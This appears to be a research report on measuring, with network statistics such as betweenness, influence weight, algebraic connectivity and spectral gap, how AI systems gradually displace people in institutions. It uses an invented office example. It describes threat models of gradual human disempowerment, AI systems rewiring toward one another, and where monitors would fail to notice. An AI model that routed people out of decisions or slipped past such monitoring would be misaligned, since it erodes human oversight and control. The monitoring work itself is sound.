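# Network measures of AI's structural role in human institutions

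## How people can be routed around, and how a network records it

Network science treats a system as a set of participants and the relations between them, and describes the pattern of those relations in numbers. Sociologists have long used such numbers to find the people an office depends on for information, and financial regulators use them to find banks whose failure would spread. Some researchers who study the risks of AI now hope to use the same numbers to detect when people lose their place in the networks through which institutions communicate, trade and decide, because AI systems have taken over connections that used to run through them. Few studies have tested this directly. Most of the relevant evidence comes from related work on banks, company email and markets where machines already trade.

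### The gradual disempowerment argument

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) named the underlying worry gradual disempowerment and contrasted it with the more familiar story in which an AI system abruptly seizes control. They start by observing that economies, states and cultures serve human interests tolerably well, but that nothing guarantees this. People steer these systems openly, by voting or choosing what to buy, and also by being needed. No economy or government has ever run without human labour and thought, and a system that depends on people has to keep them fed, educated and reasonably willing.

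AI weakens the second kind of steering when a firm or ministry replaces a person with a system that does the job better or more cheaply. Its competitors follow, and those who hold out lose ground. Nobody has to intend the overall result. Open steering then weakens too. *Position* (2025), the version of the paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, gives the example of a state that lives mainly on taxes from AI profits. Such a state has little reason to keep its citizens represented, because it no longer depends on their work. Where a system already rewards outcomes that are bad for people, AI may pursue those rewards more effectively than people did. Economic power also buys political influence and shapes culture, so a loss of human influence in one of these areas makes it harder to defend in the others. The paper describes the end point as an effectively irreversible loss of human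 influence.

Each step toward routing around people can look sensible. The *Gradual Disempowerment Monthly Roundup* reports that Albania's government appointed an AI system called Diella as a minister. Diella had begun as a chatbot that helped citizens with online services, and the government apparently hoped to reduce corruption by handing it more of public procurement over time.

Some readers of the paper doubt that the process is bad, or that it would get far. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of rough notes on the paper, raises the objections that handing decisions to AI systems with the right aims may be a good thing and that societies could deal with problems as they emerge. Measurement can't settle the first objection, because it can show that people do less but not whether they are worse off. The second objection makes measurement more useful, because a society that plans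 to deal with problems as they emerge needs a way to see them. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) disputes the assumption in gradual accounts that AI progress continues without interruption while human influence shrinks.

Kulveit and colleagues propose indicators for the economy, culture and the state. In the economy, they would track AI's share of GDP, counted separately from labour and capital; the fraction of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI systems; how much AI systems spend without supervision; and how wealth is divided between industries that rely on AI and those that rely on people. In culture, they would track the share of widely consumed content that comes mainly from AI, how common and deep relationships between people and AI systems become, and changes in how culture is passed on. For the state, they would track the complexity of legislation, as a rough proxy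 for whether people can still follow it; AI's role in courts, policy-making and security services; and whether democratic mechanisms still change outcomes. They also want to track early signs of harmful feedback between these domains.

Most of these indicators are shares or totals, which don't show where in an institution AI systems make decisions. If they make a tenth of a company's decisions, it matters a good deal whether those decisions are scattered across minor purchases or concentrated at a point that every budget request must pass through. Kulveit and colleagues write of systems that "route around human input", which is a claim about paths. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, come closer to a network measure. They expect networks to become larger, faster and denser as AI nodes replace human ones. They also warn of rewiring, in which AI systems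 come to prefer dealing with other AI systems over people because these are quicker, cheaper, more compatible or always available. They propose monitoring how often and in what proportions human-human, AI-human and AI-AI interactions occur, whether clusters of AI agents appear, and how central the AI nodes are. This is a research direction, and they report no test of it. The research group Equilibria Network has since proposed a more specific family of measures based on eigenvalues, which are numbers calculated from the network as a whole.

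### Three forms

People are "routed around" when their part in communication, exchange or decision-making shrinks because AI systems now handle it. This can happen by intermediation, bypass or nominal presence, and each leaves a different trace.

In intermediation, people who used to deal with each other directly now go through an AI system. For example, an engineer who used to ask a colleague in accounts why a payment was late now asks the company's AI assistant, which answers from notes the colleague keeps in a shared folder. The information still reaches the engineer, but the two no longer talk, and what the engineer learns depends on what the assistant selects from the notes and how it words the answer.

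In bypass, AI systems interact with each other and complete the work without a person on the path. In an everyday example, the *Monthly Roundup* quotes an account in *The Atlantic* of job applicants who write their applications with ChatGPT and employers who use automated filters to read them. The applicant and employer are still at the ends of the path, but many applicants never reach a stage where they deal with a person. Hammond and colleagues mention a smaller case, which they call harmless. Bots that someone added to an online forum to enliven its discussions began conversing among themselves and sidelined the human members.

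Nominal presence is harder to see. A person stays on the path but passes on what the AI produced without affecting it. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use AI assistants, describes users who ask for the wording of a personal message and then appear to send it exactly as written. Across an institution, the same behavior would mean that "formal authority could persist while effective influence disappeared," as *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) puts it. Nominal presence may also come early. *Who's in Charge?* expects that people will compete with teams of humans and AI assistants before they compete with AI agents working alone, and such a team's work still carries a human name, however little the human contributed.

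Using an AI draft is not enough to make someone nominal. Hospitals have tried out software that drafts replies to patients' messages for a clinician to send, and *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* found that in these pilots clinicians seldom adopted the drafts and almost always had to edit them before sending. Researchers commonly quantify this with edit distance, which counts the changes needed to turn the draft into the message that went out. A clinician who rewrites half the draft and one who sends it untouched produce the same entry in a log of who wrote to whom. (The pilots mostly used GPT-4, and better drafts may well get fewer edits.)

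### Nodes, edges and paths

A node is a participant, which can be a person, an organisation or an AI system. An edge is a recorded relation between two participants. It can have a weight that measures the strength of the relation, such as forty messages a month. It can also have a direction, as when a manager sends instructions to a clerk who never replies. A path is a sequence of edges that leads from one node to another, and its length is the number of edges in it when all edges count equally. If Ruth talks to Sam and Sam talks to Tara, a path of length two joins Ruth to Tara. Often several paths join the same two nodes, and many measures use only the shortest.

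Network scientists usually record a network as a square table called the adjacency matrix. The entry in row *i* and column *j* is the weight of the edge from node *i* to node *j*, or zero if there is no edge. The measures are calculations on this table, so two situations with the same table always give the same result.

The meaning of a result depends on what the edges represent. In a communication network, an edge from one participant to another means that the first messaged or met with the second, and its weight is usually a count of these contacts. Information can be copied, so the sender keeps it, and a path is a route along which news could travel, though it may not arrive intact. Hammond and colleagues had GPT-3.5, now several generations old, repeatedly rewrite 100 news articles in different styles, and tested after each round how many factual questions could still be answered correctly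 from the text. The rate fell from about 96% to under 60% by the eighth rewrite. A path through several AI systems may therefore carry less information than its edges indicate.

In a transaction network, an edge is a payment, a delivery or a debt, and its weight is an amount. Unlike someone who passes on news, someone who passes on money no longer has it. Direction also matters more, because goods flow one way and payment the other. A path may be a supply chain or the route by which one firm's default reaches another.

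An edge in a decision network means that one participant's input affects what another decides. The disempowerment argument is about this relation, which is also the hardest to record. Mail servers log messages and banks log payments, but influence isn't logged automatically, so researchers have to infer it from approvals, from delegated authority, or from comparing what someone recommended with what happened. A manager who signs whatever the assistant recommends keeps all their edges in the communication network, while their outgoing edges in the decision network shrink towards zero.

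### An office in three stages

An invented office with two teams of four illustrates these differences. A, B, C and D are on one team, and E, F, G and H are on the other. Every edge has weight 1 and runs both ways.

In stage 1, each person has an edge to each of their three teammates, and a single edge between D and E joins the two teams. In stage 2, the office adds an AI assistant with an edge to each of the eight people, and the old edges stay. In stage 3, only the edges to the assistant remain.

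| | Stage 1 | Stage 2 | Stage 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nodes | 8 people | 8 people, 1 assistant | 8 people, 1 assistant |
| Edges between people | 13 | 13 | 0 |
| Edges to the assistant | 0 | 8 | 8 |
| Shortest path from A to B | A–B | A–B | A–assistant–B |
| Shortest path from A to F | A–D–E–F | A–assistant–F | A–assistant–F |

In stage 2, nobody has lost a contact, and A can now reach F in two steps instead of three. But the other team's news no longer has to come through D and E, which is a loss for them. Stage 3 is complete intermediation. A real office would get there gradually, with the weights of the thirteen human edges falling from 1 towards 0 over months as asking the assistant became the easier habit. *Human empowerment in an AI society* describes the same drift in centralised systems generally, where people lose power in practice "simply through the convenience of letting the center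 take over".

The example has only one AI system, so it cannot show bypass, which would require an assistant for each team and an edge between the two assistants. Nominal presence could already be complete in stage 2. D and E might be exchanging messages that the assistant wrote and neither reads carefully, and the table would be the same.

### What a useful measure would have to do

A useful measure should react to each of the three forms. For intermediation and bypass, this depends largely on whether the record includes the AI systems as nodes. If the office logs only email among its staff, stage 3 looks like eight people who have stopped speaking to one another. Nominal presence is harder to detect because it can leave every edge in a message log unchanged. Then no calculation on that log will find it, and the measure needs other data, such as edit distance. *A few quick thoughts on measuring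 disempowerment*, a short post, suggests checking more actively for what it calls rubber-stamping, by sending the human overseer cases that they ought to flag and seeing whether they do. A commenter on the post objected that overseers also fail for institutional reasons that such a check would miss, for example when they spot a problem but do nothing for fear of liability.

The measure should also not signal a problem when a change is harmless. Hiring, team mergers, a move from email to chat and August holidays all alter the table of edges without anyone being routed around. It is harder to avoid flagging welcome uses of AI. The same post says that many proposed metrics do not separate empowering from disempowering uses. It gives the example of programmers who let AI write all their code, which need not mean that they have lost control of anything important. Its author would supplement adoption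 figures with interviews and other social research. Kulveit and colleagues likewise list the difference between augmenting people and displacing them as an open research question. Asking people whether they mind will not settle it, because Anthropic found in a study of conversations with its model Claude that users tend to view potentially disempowering exchanges favourably at the time, and rate them poorly when they seem to have acted on the result.

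Finally, the warning has to come while people can still act on it. In *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*, a RAND report that models the process with social choice theory, Moon and Boudreaux (2026) write that no widely accepted metrics exist for tracking the erosion. They also cite theories that, past some threshold, the skills and institutions people would need to take decisions back may no longer exist. The invented office has a small-scale version of this threshold. If the assistant breaks down in stage 2, the office returns to stage 1 with all thirteen human edges in place, but if it breaks down in stage 3, eight people are left with no edges. A useful measure would have to respond in the months between the assistant's installation and stage 3, while the human edges are thinning but still there. One that changes only at stage 3 is too late to be of much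 use, and one that raises the alarm on the day of installation will soon be ignored.

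## Centrality measures and the share held by people

A centrality measure gives every node a number for how important its position in the network is. *Bringing Order to Network Centrality Measures* (Exarchakos, van der Hofstad and colleagues, 2026) cites a database of more than 400 such measures and notes that most have no tractable mathematical relation to one another. *Zoo of Centralities* (Shvydun, 2025) lists a dozen variants of betweenness alone. Linton Freeman, whose definitions much of the field still uses, wrote in *Centrality in social networks* that everyone agreed only that centrality was important.

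Any of these measures can give people's share of the centrality in a network, which is the sum of the human nodes' scores divided by the sum of all nodes' scores. The share depends heavily on which measure is used.

### Five measures

A node's degree is the number of edges it has, or their total weight if the edges are weighted. The degree of node *i* is *dᵢ* = Σⱼ *aᵢⱼ*, where *aᵢⱼ* is the entry for nodes *i* and *j* in the adjacency matrix. Degree measures how much a participant deals directly with others, regardless of who they are.

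Betweenness answers how much of the traffic between other participants would pass through a node if everything took the shortest route:

*B*(*v*) = Σ *σₛₜ*(*v*) / *σₛₜ*

The sum runs over all pairs *s* and *t* that do not include *v*. *σₛₜ* is the number of shortest paths between *s* and *t*, and *σₛₜ*(*v*) is the number of those that pass through *v*. If a pair has two shortest paths and *v* is on one of them, the pair adds a half to the sum. *A measure of betweenness centrality* describes the result as the extent of an actor's control over information that flows between others. In some laboratory experiments on exchange, however, the most central participants had little power.

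Eigenvector centrality gives a node a higher score when its contacts are themselves well connected. Each node's score is proportional to the sum of its neighbours' scores: *xᵢ* = (1/*λ*) Σⱼ *aᵢⱼxⱼ*. The scores depend on one another, so they are solved for together. Multiplying the adjacency matrix by the right list of scores returns the same list scaled by a constant *λ*. Such a list is called an eigenvector, and the measure uses the one with the largest *λ*.

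Influence weight comes from a model of opinion that the statistician Morris DeGroot published in 1974. Every participant starts with a numerical opinion and in each round replaces it with a weighted average of their neighbours' opinions. The weights form a matrix *T*, where *Tᵢⱼ* is the share of attention that *i* gives to *j*, so each row adds up to 1. Golub and Jackson (2010) worked out what the model implies for large societies in *Naïve Learning in Social Networks and the Wisdom of Crowds*. If attention can travel from any participant to any other, directly or through others, and the opinions do not oscillate, everyone ends with the same weighted average of the starting opinions. The weight *sᵢ* on participant *i*'s starting opinion satisfies *sᵢ* = Σⱼ *sⱼTⱼᵢ*, so participants have influence if influential participants listen to them. When every edge runs both ways and all participants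 divide their attention equally among their neighbours, the formula reduces to *sᵢ* = *dᵢ* / Σⱼ *dⱼ*, which is participant *i*'s share of total degree.

The sociologist Ronald Burt's constraint measures how little room a participant has to manoeuvre. It rests on his idea of a structural hole, a gap between people or groups who have no direct contact. Someone with contacts on both sides of the gap hears things early and can choose what to carry across, while someone whose contacts all know one another has no such choice. The formula is

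*cᵢ* = Σⱼ (*pᵢⱼ* + Σₖ *pᵢₖpₖⱼ*)²

where *j* runs over *i*'s contacts, *k* over third parties, and *pᵢⱼ* is the share of *i*'s total edge weight that goes to *j*. The second term adds the indirect ties that lead back to the same contact. A low value is an advantage. LibreTexts' *Betweenness Centrality* illustrates the underlying point with a professor who wants to reach the chancellor and holds posts in two departments. With a second channel for the request, the professor depends less on either go-between.

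### The office, measured

In stage 1 of the invented office, the only edge between the two teams joins D and E. Every shortest path from A, B or C to the four people on the other team runs through D, so D lies between 3 × 4 = 12 pairs of people. E also lies between 12 pairs, for the same reason, and nobody else lies between any.

Stage 2 adds the assistant. A and F are now two steps apart through the assistant and three through D and E, so D loses all nine pairs that join A, B or C with F, G or H. D's other three pairs join A, B or C with E. The routes through D and the assistant are equally short for these pairs, so D keeps half of each, or 1.5 in total. In stage 3, all 28 pairs of people depend on the assistant.

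| | Stage 1 | Stage 2 | Stage 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Betweenness of D, and of E | 12 | 1.5 | 0 |
| Betweenness of the assistant | – | 12 | 28 |
| Human share of betweenness | 100% | 20% | 0% |
| Human share of degree and of influence weight | 100% | 81% | 50% |
| Human share of summed eigenvector centrality | 100% | 83% | 74% |
| Constraint on A | 0.87 | 0.66 | 1.00 |
| Constraint on D | 0.58 | 0.52 | 1.00 |
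| Constraint on the assistant | – | 0.39 | 0.13 |

Most of the fall in betweenness comes in stage 2, when nobody has lost a contact. Betweenness is therefore an early signal, but it drops as soon as the AI is installed. The human share of degree moves more slowly. It cannot drop below half as long as AI systems have edges only to people, because every edge then has at least one human end. The 50% in stage 3 is therefore the lowest possible figure, although it looks like a halfway point.

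In stage 2, D has lost seven-eighths of their betweenness but is slightly better off by constraint, because the assistant is one more contact. Both descriptions are reasonable, since D controls less of what passes between other people but has more ways to get what D needs. Constraint jumps to 1 only in stage 3, where each person depends on a single contact.

The human share also depends on small conventions. Some researchers count the two ends of a path as lying on it. *A measure of betweenness centrality* does so, and notes that this only adds a constant to every node's score. The constant leaves a ranking unchanged but can change a share greatly. In the office it adds 8 to each node, and the human share of betweenness then goes from 100% to 77% to 64%, instead of from 100% to 20% to 0%. For eigenvector centrality, the assistant holds 26% of the total in stage 3 if one adds up the scores,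 and 50% if one first squares them, which is how software commonly scales an eigenvector. Anyone who publishes a human share has to state these choices, because shares are comparable only if the choices match.

All the measures rank the assistant first in stage 3, because the network is then a star with the assistant at its centre. Freeman reduced the measures of his day to degree, betweenness and closeness (how near a node is to all the others), and *A Graph-theoretic perspective on centrality* reports his observation that all three reach their maximum at the centre of a star. Exarchakos and colleagues compare measures by the overlap between their lists of top nodes, and in their tests on citation and web networks, different formulas sometimes picked nearly the same nodes. But the human share depends on the size of the scores, so measures that agree on which node comes first can still give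 shares as far apart as 0% and 74%.

In less tidy networks the order differs as well. Price, AlMuhanna and colleagues (2026), in *Let There Be Claws*, mapped Moltbook, a forum built for AI agents, by joining accounts that had posted in the same sub-forum. Only four accounts appeared in both the top ten by degree and the top ten by betweenness. The ten highest degrees were within 2% of one another, while the fifth-highest betweenness was about a tenth of the highest, and the account that came first by betweenness was not in the top ten by degree at all. (Their record was incomplete, and gaps can shift any of these values.)

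### An assistant that never updates

The influence weights for stage 3 apply only if opinions settle. In a pure star, the people all adopt the assistant's opinion while the assistant adopts the average of theirs, so the two swap back and forth forever. Golub and Jackson give a three-node star as an example of a network that never settles. Opinions in the star do settle if participants give some weight to their own current view. If they all give it the same fraction of their attention, the assistant's influence weight stays at 50%. If they each count themselves as one more neighbour, it is 36%.

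A more important assumption is that the assistant listens as much as it is listened to. If it instead never changes its starting opinion, while every other node updates and listens to it, directly or through other nodes, the assistant has a long-run influence of 100%, whatever its degree. Golub and Jackson note a narrower case, in which all agents listen to just one particular agent and their beliefs converge to that agent's initial information.

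In stage 2, most people give the assistant only a quarter of their attention, and D and E give it a fifth. But after ten rounds, its opinion makes up about nine-tenths of everyone's. If A were the only person with an edge to it, the office would still reach the same opinion, only later. This is because the eight people keep passing around what they have absorbed from the assistant but never influence the assistant themselves.

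How closely a real assistant resembles this node depends on what people ask it. It is not stubborn when it reports what colleagues wrote in a shared folder, because its answers change when the notes do. When someone asks which of two suppliers looks more reliable, the answer may depend more on its training, which one office's conversations do not normally alter. People are also less pliable than they are in the model. If someone always gives some weight to their original opinion, the assistant's share of influence stays below 100%. The 100% figure is best read as the limit towards which an office drifts if it consults the assistant repeatedly and never corrects it.

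Golub and Jackson suppose that every participant starts with an independent, imperfect estimate of some true value. Their main result is that a growing society converges on the truth exactly when the influence of its most influential member shrinks towards zero. Otherwise that member's error continues to affect the consensus. This applies directly to a widely shared assistant. If a thousand offices like the one in stage 2 all use the same assistant, no person has more than about 0.01% of the influence weight, but the assistant still has 19%, and it would still have 19% with a million offices. This is less worrying if the assistant's estimate is very good, but the theorem excludes that case by assuming that everyone's estimate contains a minimum amount of error.

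### Unused licences and edges weighted by use

If a company buys an assistant licence for all its staff, a network built from the list of licence holders links everyone to the assistant. That network has the edges of stage 2, so the human share of betweenness is 20% even if nobody has ever opened the program.

Weighting the edges by use removes this false alarm, because an assistant that nobody consults gets edges of weight zero and every figure returns to its stage 1 value. The influence weight also responds gradually, as an early warning should, and in proportion to use when use is light. If the edges to the assistant carry a tenth of the traffic of an edge between colleagues, the assistant has 3% of the influence weight. At equal traffic it has 19%. As the human edges then fall to a half and a quarter of their former weight, the assistant's share rises to 28% and 36%, moving toward 50%.

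Betweenness works less well with weighted edges. The usual method sets an edge's length to one divided by its weight, so busier edges are shorter. In the office, the assistant then has no betweenness until its edges reach two-thirds of the weight of the human ones. Once its edges are even slightly heavier than the human ones, every shortest path between the teams runs through the assistant except the direct one between D and E. No person then lies between any two others, so the human share is zero. A moderate change in habits therefore moves the human share from 100% to zero, because betweenness counts only the shortest routes and ignores those that are slightly longer. Freeman, Borgatti and White (1991), in *Centrality in valued graphs*, proposed an alternative that treats edges as pipes with limited capacity and calculates how much of the flow depends on each node, so longer routes count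 too.

Message counts measure how much people use AI, which can differ from how much they rely on it. Twenty questions about meeting rooms count for more than one about whom to dismiss. Where records allow, weights based on what people did with the answers would be better.

### What each measure assumes about the flow

Stephen Borgatti argued in *Centrality and network flow* (2005) that every centrality measure implicitly assumes something about how things move through the network. He classified flows by the routes they take and how they spread. A flow may follow only the shortest paths, visit no node twice, revisit nodes but never reuse an edge, or move without restriction. It may spread by transfer, where an item leaves one node when it arrives at the next, or by copying, either to one neighbour at a time or to all of them at once. A measure gives the expected result, such as how often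 traffic passes a node, for the flow it assumes, but it gives what Borgatti calls the "wrong" answer when applied to a different flow.

Betweenness assumes that items are transferred from node to node along shortest paths. Eigenvector centrality assumes that each node copies items to all its neighbours at once, with no restriction on the route. Degree fits several flows. One is a single item that wanders at random for a long time, because such an item visits each node in proportion to the node's degree. The scheme matches measures to the flows in an institution roughly as follows.

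| | How it moves | Route | Closest measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Messages | The sender keeps a copy | Loose, often back to people who already know | Eigenvector centrality, or influence weight for opinions |
| Payments | The money leaves the payer | Onward from firm to firm, sometimes in circles | Weighted degree, or a betweenness based on random walks |
| Approvals | One request goes from desk to desk | Short, towards a known signatory | Betweenness |

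The table fits some cases only loosely. An email to one named person behaves differently from gossip, and a bank transfer that clears through a fixed intermediary is closer to the approvals because its destination is known. Still, the table implies that betweenness, the measure that changes most when an AI intermediary is added, is poorly suited to messages, which are the records researchers most often have. If A tells D something, D tells E and E mentions it to F, the news can still travel that way even when the assistant provides a shorter route from A to F.

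Betweenness also gives every pair equal weight, so A's need to reach F counts as much as A's need to reach B, although the two teams may have little to discuss. The thesis *Analysis of network flows in complex networks* tested such assumptions against five sets of recorded journeys, two from passenger transport and three from people finding their way through games. A few pairs of nodes accounted for a large part of the traffic, and many pairs had almost none. Recalculating betweenness and closeness from the real journeys left the overall rankings surprisingly similar but moved individual nodes a long way, including some near the top. The standard measures are therefore more reliable for describing a network in general than for judging whether two particular people have lost their role.

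Many approval systems log every step a request passes through. An institution with such a log can count the requests that went through each person, and those that went through no person, without assuming shortest paths or equal demand. The second count measures bypass directly, but neither count detects nominal presence.

### Brokers, gatekeepers and supervisors

A centrality score describes a position, not its occupant, so the same score can mean different things for a person and for an AI system. In *Collective Cognition in Hybrid Groups*, Hemmatian, Baltaji and Varshney (2026) review research on human teams and on groups of AI agents, and use it to predict what happens when the two mix. They describe several positions that matter little in groups made up only of people or only of AI agents but become central in mixed groups. They call many of their predictions conjectures, including those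 about brokers, gatekeepers and supervisors.

An AI broker spans a structural hole when it connects groups of people who otherwise have no contact. The assistant in stage 3 is an extreme case, with a constraint of 0.13 compared with 1 for everyone else. Hemmatian and colleagues expect such a broker to spread information faster and bring in ideas from elsewhere. They also expect it to distort information by compressing and translating it, and to make the groups it connects more alike. Betweenness measures how much traffic depends on the broker but doesn't measure how the broker changes that traffic.

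A human gatekeeper controls what goes into and out of a group of AI agents, which affects how much gets through and how varied it is. A human supervisor checks what the agents produce, which affects how far errors spread. Hemmatian and colleagues predict trouble when an institution picks the wrong role, for example a gatekeeper where the main danger is error, or a supervisor where the main difficulty is volume.

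Gatekeepers and supervisors can have very different betweenness scores. Suppose three colleagues need work from four AI agents, and the members of each group are all in contact with one another. If a fourth person is in contact with everyone and is the only link between the groups, this gatekeeper has a betweenness of 3 × 4 = 12, and the human share is 100%. Now suppose the agents deliver directly to the three colleagues, while the fourth person becomes a supervisor who receives a copy of everything and can recall bad work. Everyone is now in direct contact with everyone else, so all betweenness is zero and the human share is undefined (zero divided by zero). Yet the supervisor may prevent more harm than the gatekeeper did, particularly if the gatekeeper forwarded everything unread.

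The human share can be high even when a person has too little time to check the work of AI agents. One person who directs eight agents that don't deal with each other is at the centre of a star, like the assistant in stage 3, with a betweenness of 28 and a human share of 100%. Hemmatian and colleagues predict that the output of such an arrangement grows with the number of agents while the checking accumulates at the one human node. If each agent completes fifty pieces of work in an eight-hour day, the person has 72 seconds to check each piece. Adding agents raises the person's betweenness and shortens that time.

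These measures can entirely miss an AI system that decides who connects to whom, or who sees what, without taking part in the exchange. Hemmatian and colleagues consider this position more consequential than the broker's, and cite an experiment in which an AI planner raised cooperation among people by changing the ties between them. A scheduling system that decides which teams meet, or a feed that decides whose posts colleagues see, has the same kind of influence. In a record of who talks to whom, such a system has no edges, so its degree and betweenness are zero, and the human share stays at 100% however much the system changes other people's ties. It can score above zero only in a network of decisions, where it has an edge to every person whose contacts it chooses.

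## Algebraic connectivity and other eigenvalue measures

Eigenvalue measures describe a whole network, unlike centrality scores, which describe single nodes. The best known is algebraic connectivity, written λ2, which is low when a network is close to splitting into disconnected parts. Equilibria Network has proposed λ2 and some related measures as signs that people and AI systems are separating, or that AI systems reach agreement before people can respond.

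### The Laplacian and the disagreement sum

The calculation starts from the Laplacian, a table *L* with each node's total edge weight on the diagonal and minus the edge weights elsewhere. In stage 1 of the invented office, D has edges of weight 1 to A, B, C and E, so D's row has a 4 in D's column, −1 in the columns of those four people, and 0 in the rest. Every row of *L* adds up to zero.

Suppose each participant has a number, such as an opinion or a price, and *x* is the list of these numbers. Then

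*xᵀLx* = Σ *aᵢⱼ*(*xᵢ* − *xⱼ*)²

where the sum runs over all edges. Each edge contributes the squared difference between its two ends, times its weight. Olfati-Saber, Fax and Murray (2007), in *Consensus and Cooperation in Networked Multi-Agent Systems*, use half this sum as a measure of disagreement. It is zero when everyone agrees. If one team in the office holds the value 1 and the other −1, the twelve edges inside the teams contribute nothing and the edge between D and E contributes 2² = 4.

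λ2 is the smallest disagreement sum that a network allows for differences of a given size. Formally, it is the minimum of *xᵀLx* / Σ *xᵢ*² over all lists that add up to zero, a condition that excludes the case in which everyone agrees. The two-team list gives 4/8 = 0.5. Moving D and E towards each other lowers the result. With 1 for A, B and C, 0.65 for D, and the same values with a minus sign for the other team, the ratio is 0.354, and no list does better. So λ2 is 0.354 (exactly 3 − √7), and this list is the Fiedler vector. Its signs divide the office into its two teams, because the cheapest place for a disagreement is across the weakest connection.

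λ2 is also the second-smallest eigenvalue of *L*. The smallest is always zero, and its eigenvector is the list in which everyone has the same value. Fiedler (1973), in *Algebraic connectivity of graphs*, introduced the name and proved that λ2 is zero exactly when the network is in separate pieces. He also proved that a new edge between existing nodes never lowers it.

### Speed and bottlenecks

λ2 is mainly used to predict how fast a network settles. Suppose each participant moves steadily towards their neighbours, at a rate that depends on the distance between them and the strength of the edge, so that *dx*/*dt* = −*Lx*. Each eigenvector is then a pattern of disagreement that fades at its own rate, as *e*^(−*λt*). In stage 1, every pattern except the split between the teams has an eigenvalue of 4 or more, so it halves within 0.17 units of time. The split between the teams lasts longest,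 fading at rate λ2 and taking 1.96 units to halve. Olfati-Saber and colleagues report that in a network of 1,000 nodes with ten neighbours each, replacing some local edges with random long-range ones can make λ2 more than 1,500 times as large.

When every edge runs both ways, this process ends at the plain average of the starting values, so every participant counts equally. λ2 affects only how fast the network gets there. In DeGroot's model, by contrast, participants with more connections have more influence on the final value.

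λ2 also gives limits on how severe a network's worst bottleneck can be. For every group with at most half the nodes, divide the total weight of the edges that leave the group by its number of members, and let *h* be the smallest result. In stage 1, a single edge leaves a team of four, so *h* is 0.25. Cheeger's inequality, in the form that applies to *L*, is

λ2 / 2 ≤ *h* ≤ √(2 *d*ₘₐₓ λ2)

where *d*ₘₐₓ is the largest total edge weight of any node. A high λ2 therefore rules out a severe bottleneck, and a λ2 close to zero guarantees one. In between, the guarantee is loose. For stage 1, the inequality places *h* only somewhere between 0.18 and 1.68.

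Writers sometimes leave *d*ₘₐₓ out of the upper limit on *h*. *Geometry of Reason* (2026), a paper on mathematical reasoning in language models, gives the limit as √(2λ2). This is correct if no node's total weight exceeds 1, or for a normalised Laplacian when group size is measured by edge weight, but not for *L* in general. In a group of twelve people who all know one another, λ2 is 12 and *h* is 6, but the formula gives an upper limit of √24, or about 4.9.

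### Three meanings of "spectral gap"

Equilibria Network calls λ2 the spectral gap, while other authors use the term for the difference between the two largest eigenvalues of whatever matrix they are using. This report defines it using the random-walk matrix, which is the adjacency matrix with each row divided by its total. Each entry is the probability that someone wandering along the edges moves from one node to another, and the largest eigenvalue is 1. The spectral gap is 1 minus the second-largest eigenvalue in absolute value. Bos and Bosi (2026) use this definition in *AI Contagion in Social Networks*. *How Homophily Affects Diffusion and Learning in Networks* (2008) explains that the second eigenvalue is a good proxy for how slowly repeated averaging converges, and links it to homophily, the tendency of people to deal mostly with others like themselves. Greater homophily makes the gap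 smaller and agreement slower.

The two quantities also differ in scale. The gap lies between 0 and 1 and stays the same if every edge weight doubles, whereas λ2 doubles. A company that starts to log chat as well as email could therefore double its λ2 without any change in who talks to whom.

### The office again

| | Stage 1 | Stage 2 | Stage 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| λ2 of the whole network | 0.354 | 1.354 | 1 |
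| λ2 among the people alone | 0.354 | 0.354 | 0 |
| Spectral gap | 0.11 | 0.33 | 0 |
| Spectral gap if everyone gives half their attention to their own view | 0.06 | 0.16 | 0.50 |

Adding a node with an edge of weight 1 to everyone raises λ2 by exactly 1, which follows from a step in one of Fiedler's proofs and explains the 1.354 in stage 2. Stage 3 is a star, and every star with at least two outer nodes has a λ2 of 1. The office ends with nearly three times the λ2 it began with, although no two people are still directly linked. The measure is correct here, since news does travel quickly through a hub that everyone consults. However, Hemmatian and colleagues conjecture that an AI hub makes a group converge faster but risks premature consensus on hard problems, unless someone deliberately keeps the hub's contributions varied.

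A change in λ2 can't be interpreted without knowing which edges changed. People can produce the same rise without an assistant. If C gets to know F and B gets to know G, λ2 goes from 0.354 to 1.27. If A and H then meet as well, it reaches 2, higher than at any stage with the assistant. λ2 can also fall when someone joins. If the office in stage 2 hires a newcomer who at first consults only the assistant, λ2 drops from 1.354 to 1, the same value as in stage 3, where no two people talk to each other.

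The Fiedler vector does not help to find the assistant, the node on which everyone depends. In stage 2 the vector still divides the two teams, but the assistant's entry is zero, so it is on neither side. In stage 3, seven independent eigenvectors share the value λ2 = 1, so software will return an arbitrary division of the eight people. The assistant's entry is zero in all seven.

The Fiedler vector puts the assistant alone on one side if people hardly use it. This happens when an edge to the assistant has less than about 4% of the weight of an edge between colleagues, because the weakest connection in the office is then the one between the assistant and everybody else. A monitor that looked for a division between people and AI would report one in this office only while the assistant was nearly idle.

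λ2 among the people alone behaves better. It falls in proportion as the human edges thin, to 0.177 at half their former weight, and reaches zero when the last path between two groups of people disappears. It would also fall during the August holidays, and installing the assistant doesn't move it at all, so it measures the loss of human contact and leaves open whether AI is the cause.

The spectral gap depends on how much weight the model gives people's own views. It is zero in stage 3 because opinions in a pure star never settle. If everyone in the office gives half their attention to their own view, stage 3 has the largest gap of the three stages instead of the smallest.

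### The Equilibria Network proposal

In a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, Equilibria Network notes that gradual disempowerment could affect markets, information networks and politics together, while each field has its own models. It describes all three as networks whose participants pass messages along the edges. The messages are prices in markets, beliefs in information networks, and preferences and votes in democracies. If this is right, the same eigenvalues should be informative in each. λ2 would measure how fast a system settles, the Fiedler vector would show its main division, and the higher eigenvalues would indicate its capacity for patterns more complicated than a split into two camps.

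The post recommends monitoring three things wherever AI agents take part alongside people:

- the betweenness of people at the bridges between mechanisms, for example between the market and the news that traders read, or between public debate and government;
- λ2 inside the AI group divided by λ2 inside the human group, where a rising ratio would mean that AI systems increasingly reach agreement among themselves before people do;
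- whether the Fiedler vector divides people from AI systems, as opposed to dividing the network by topic, function or place.

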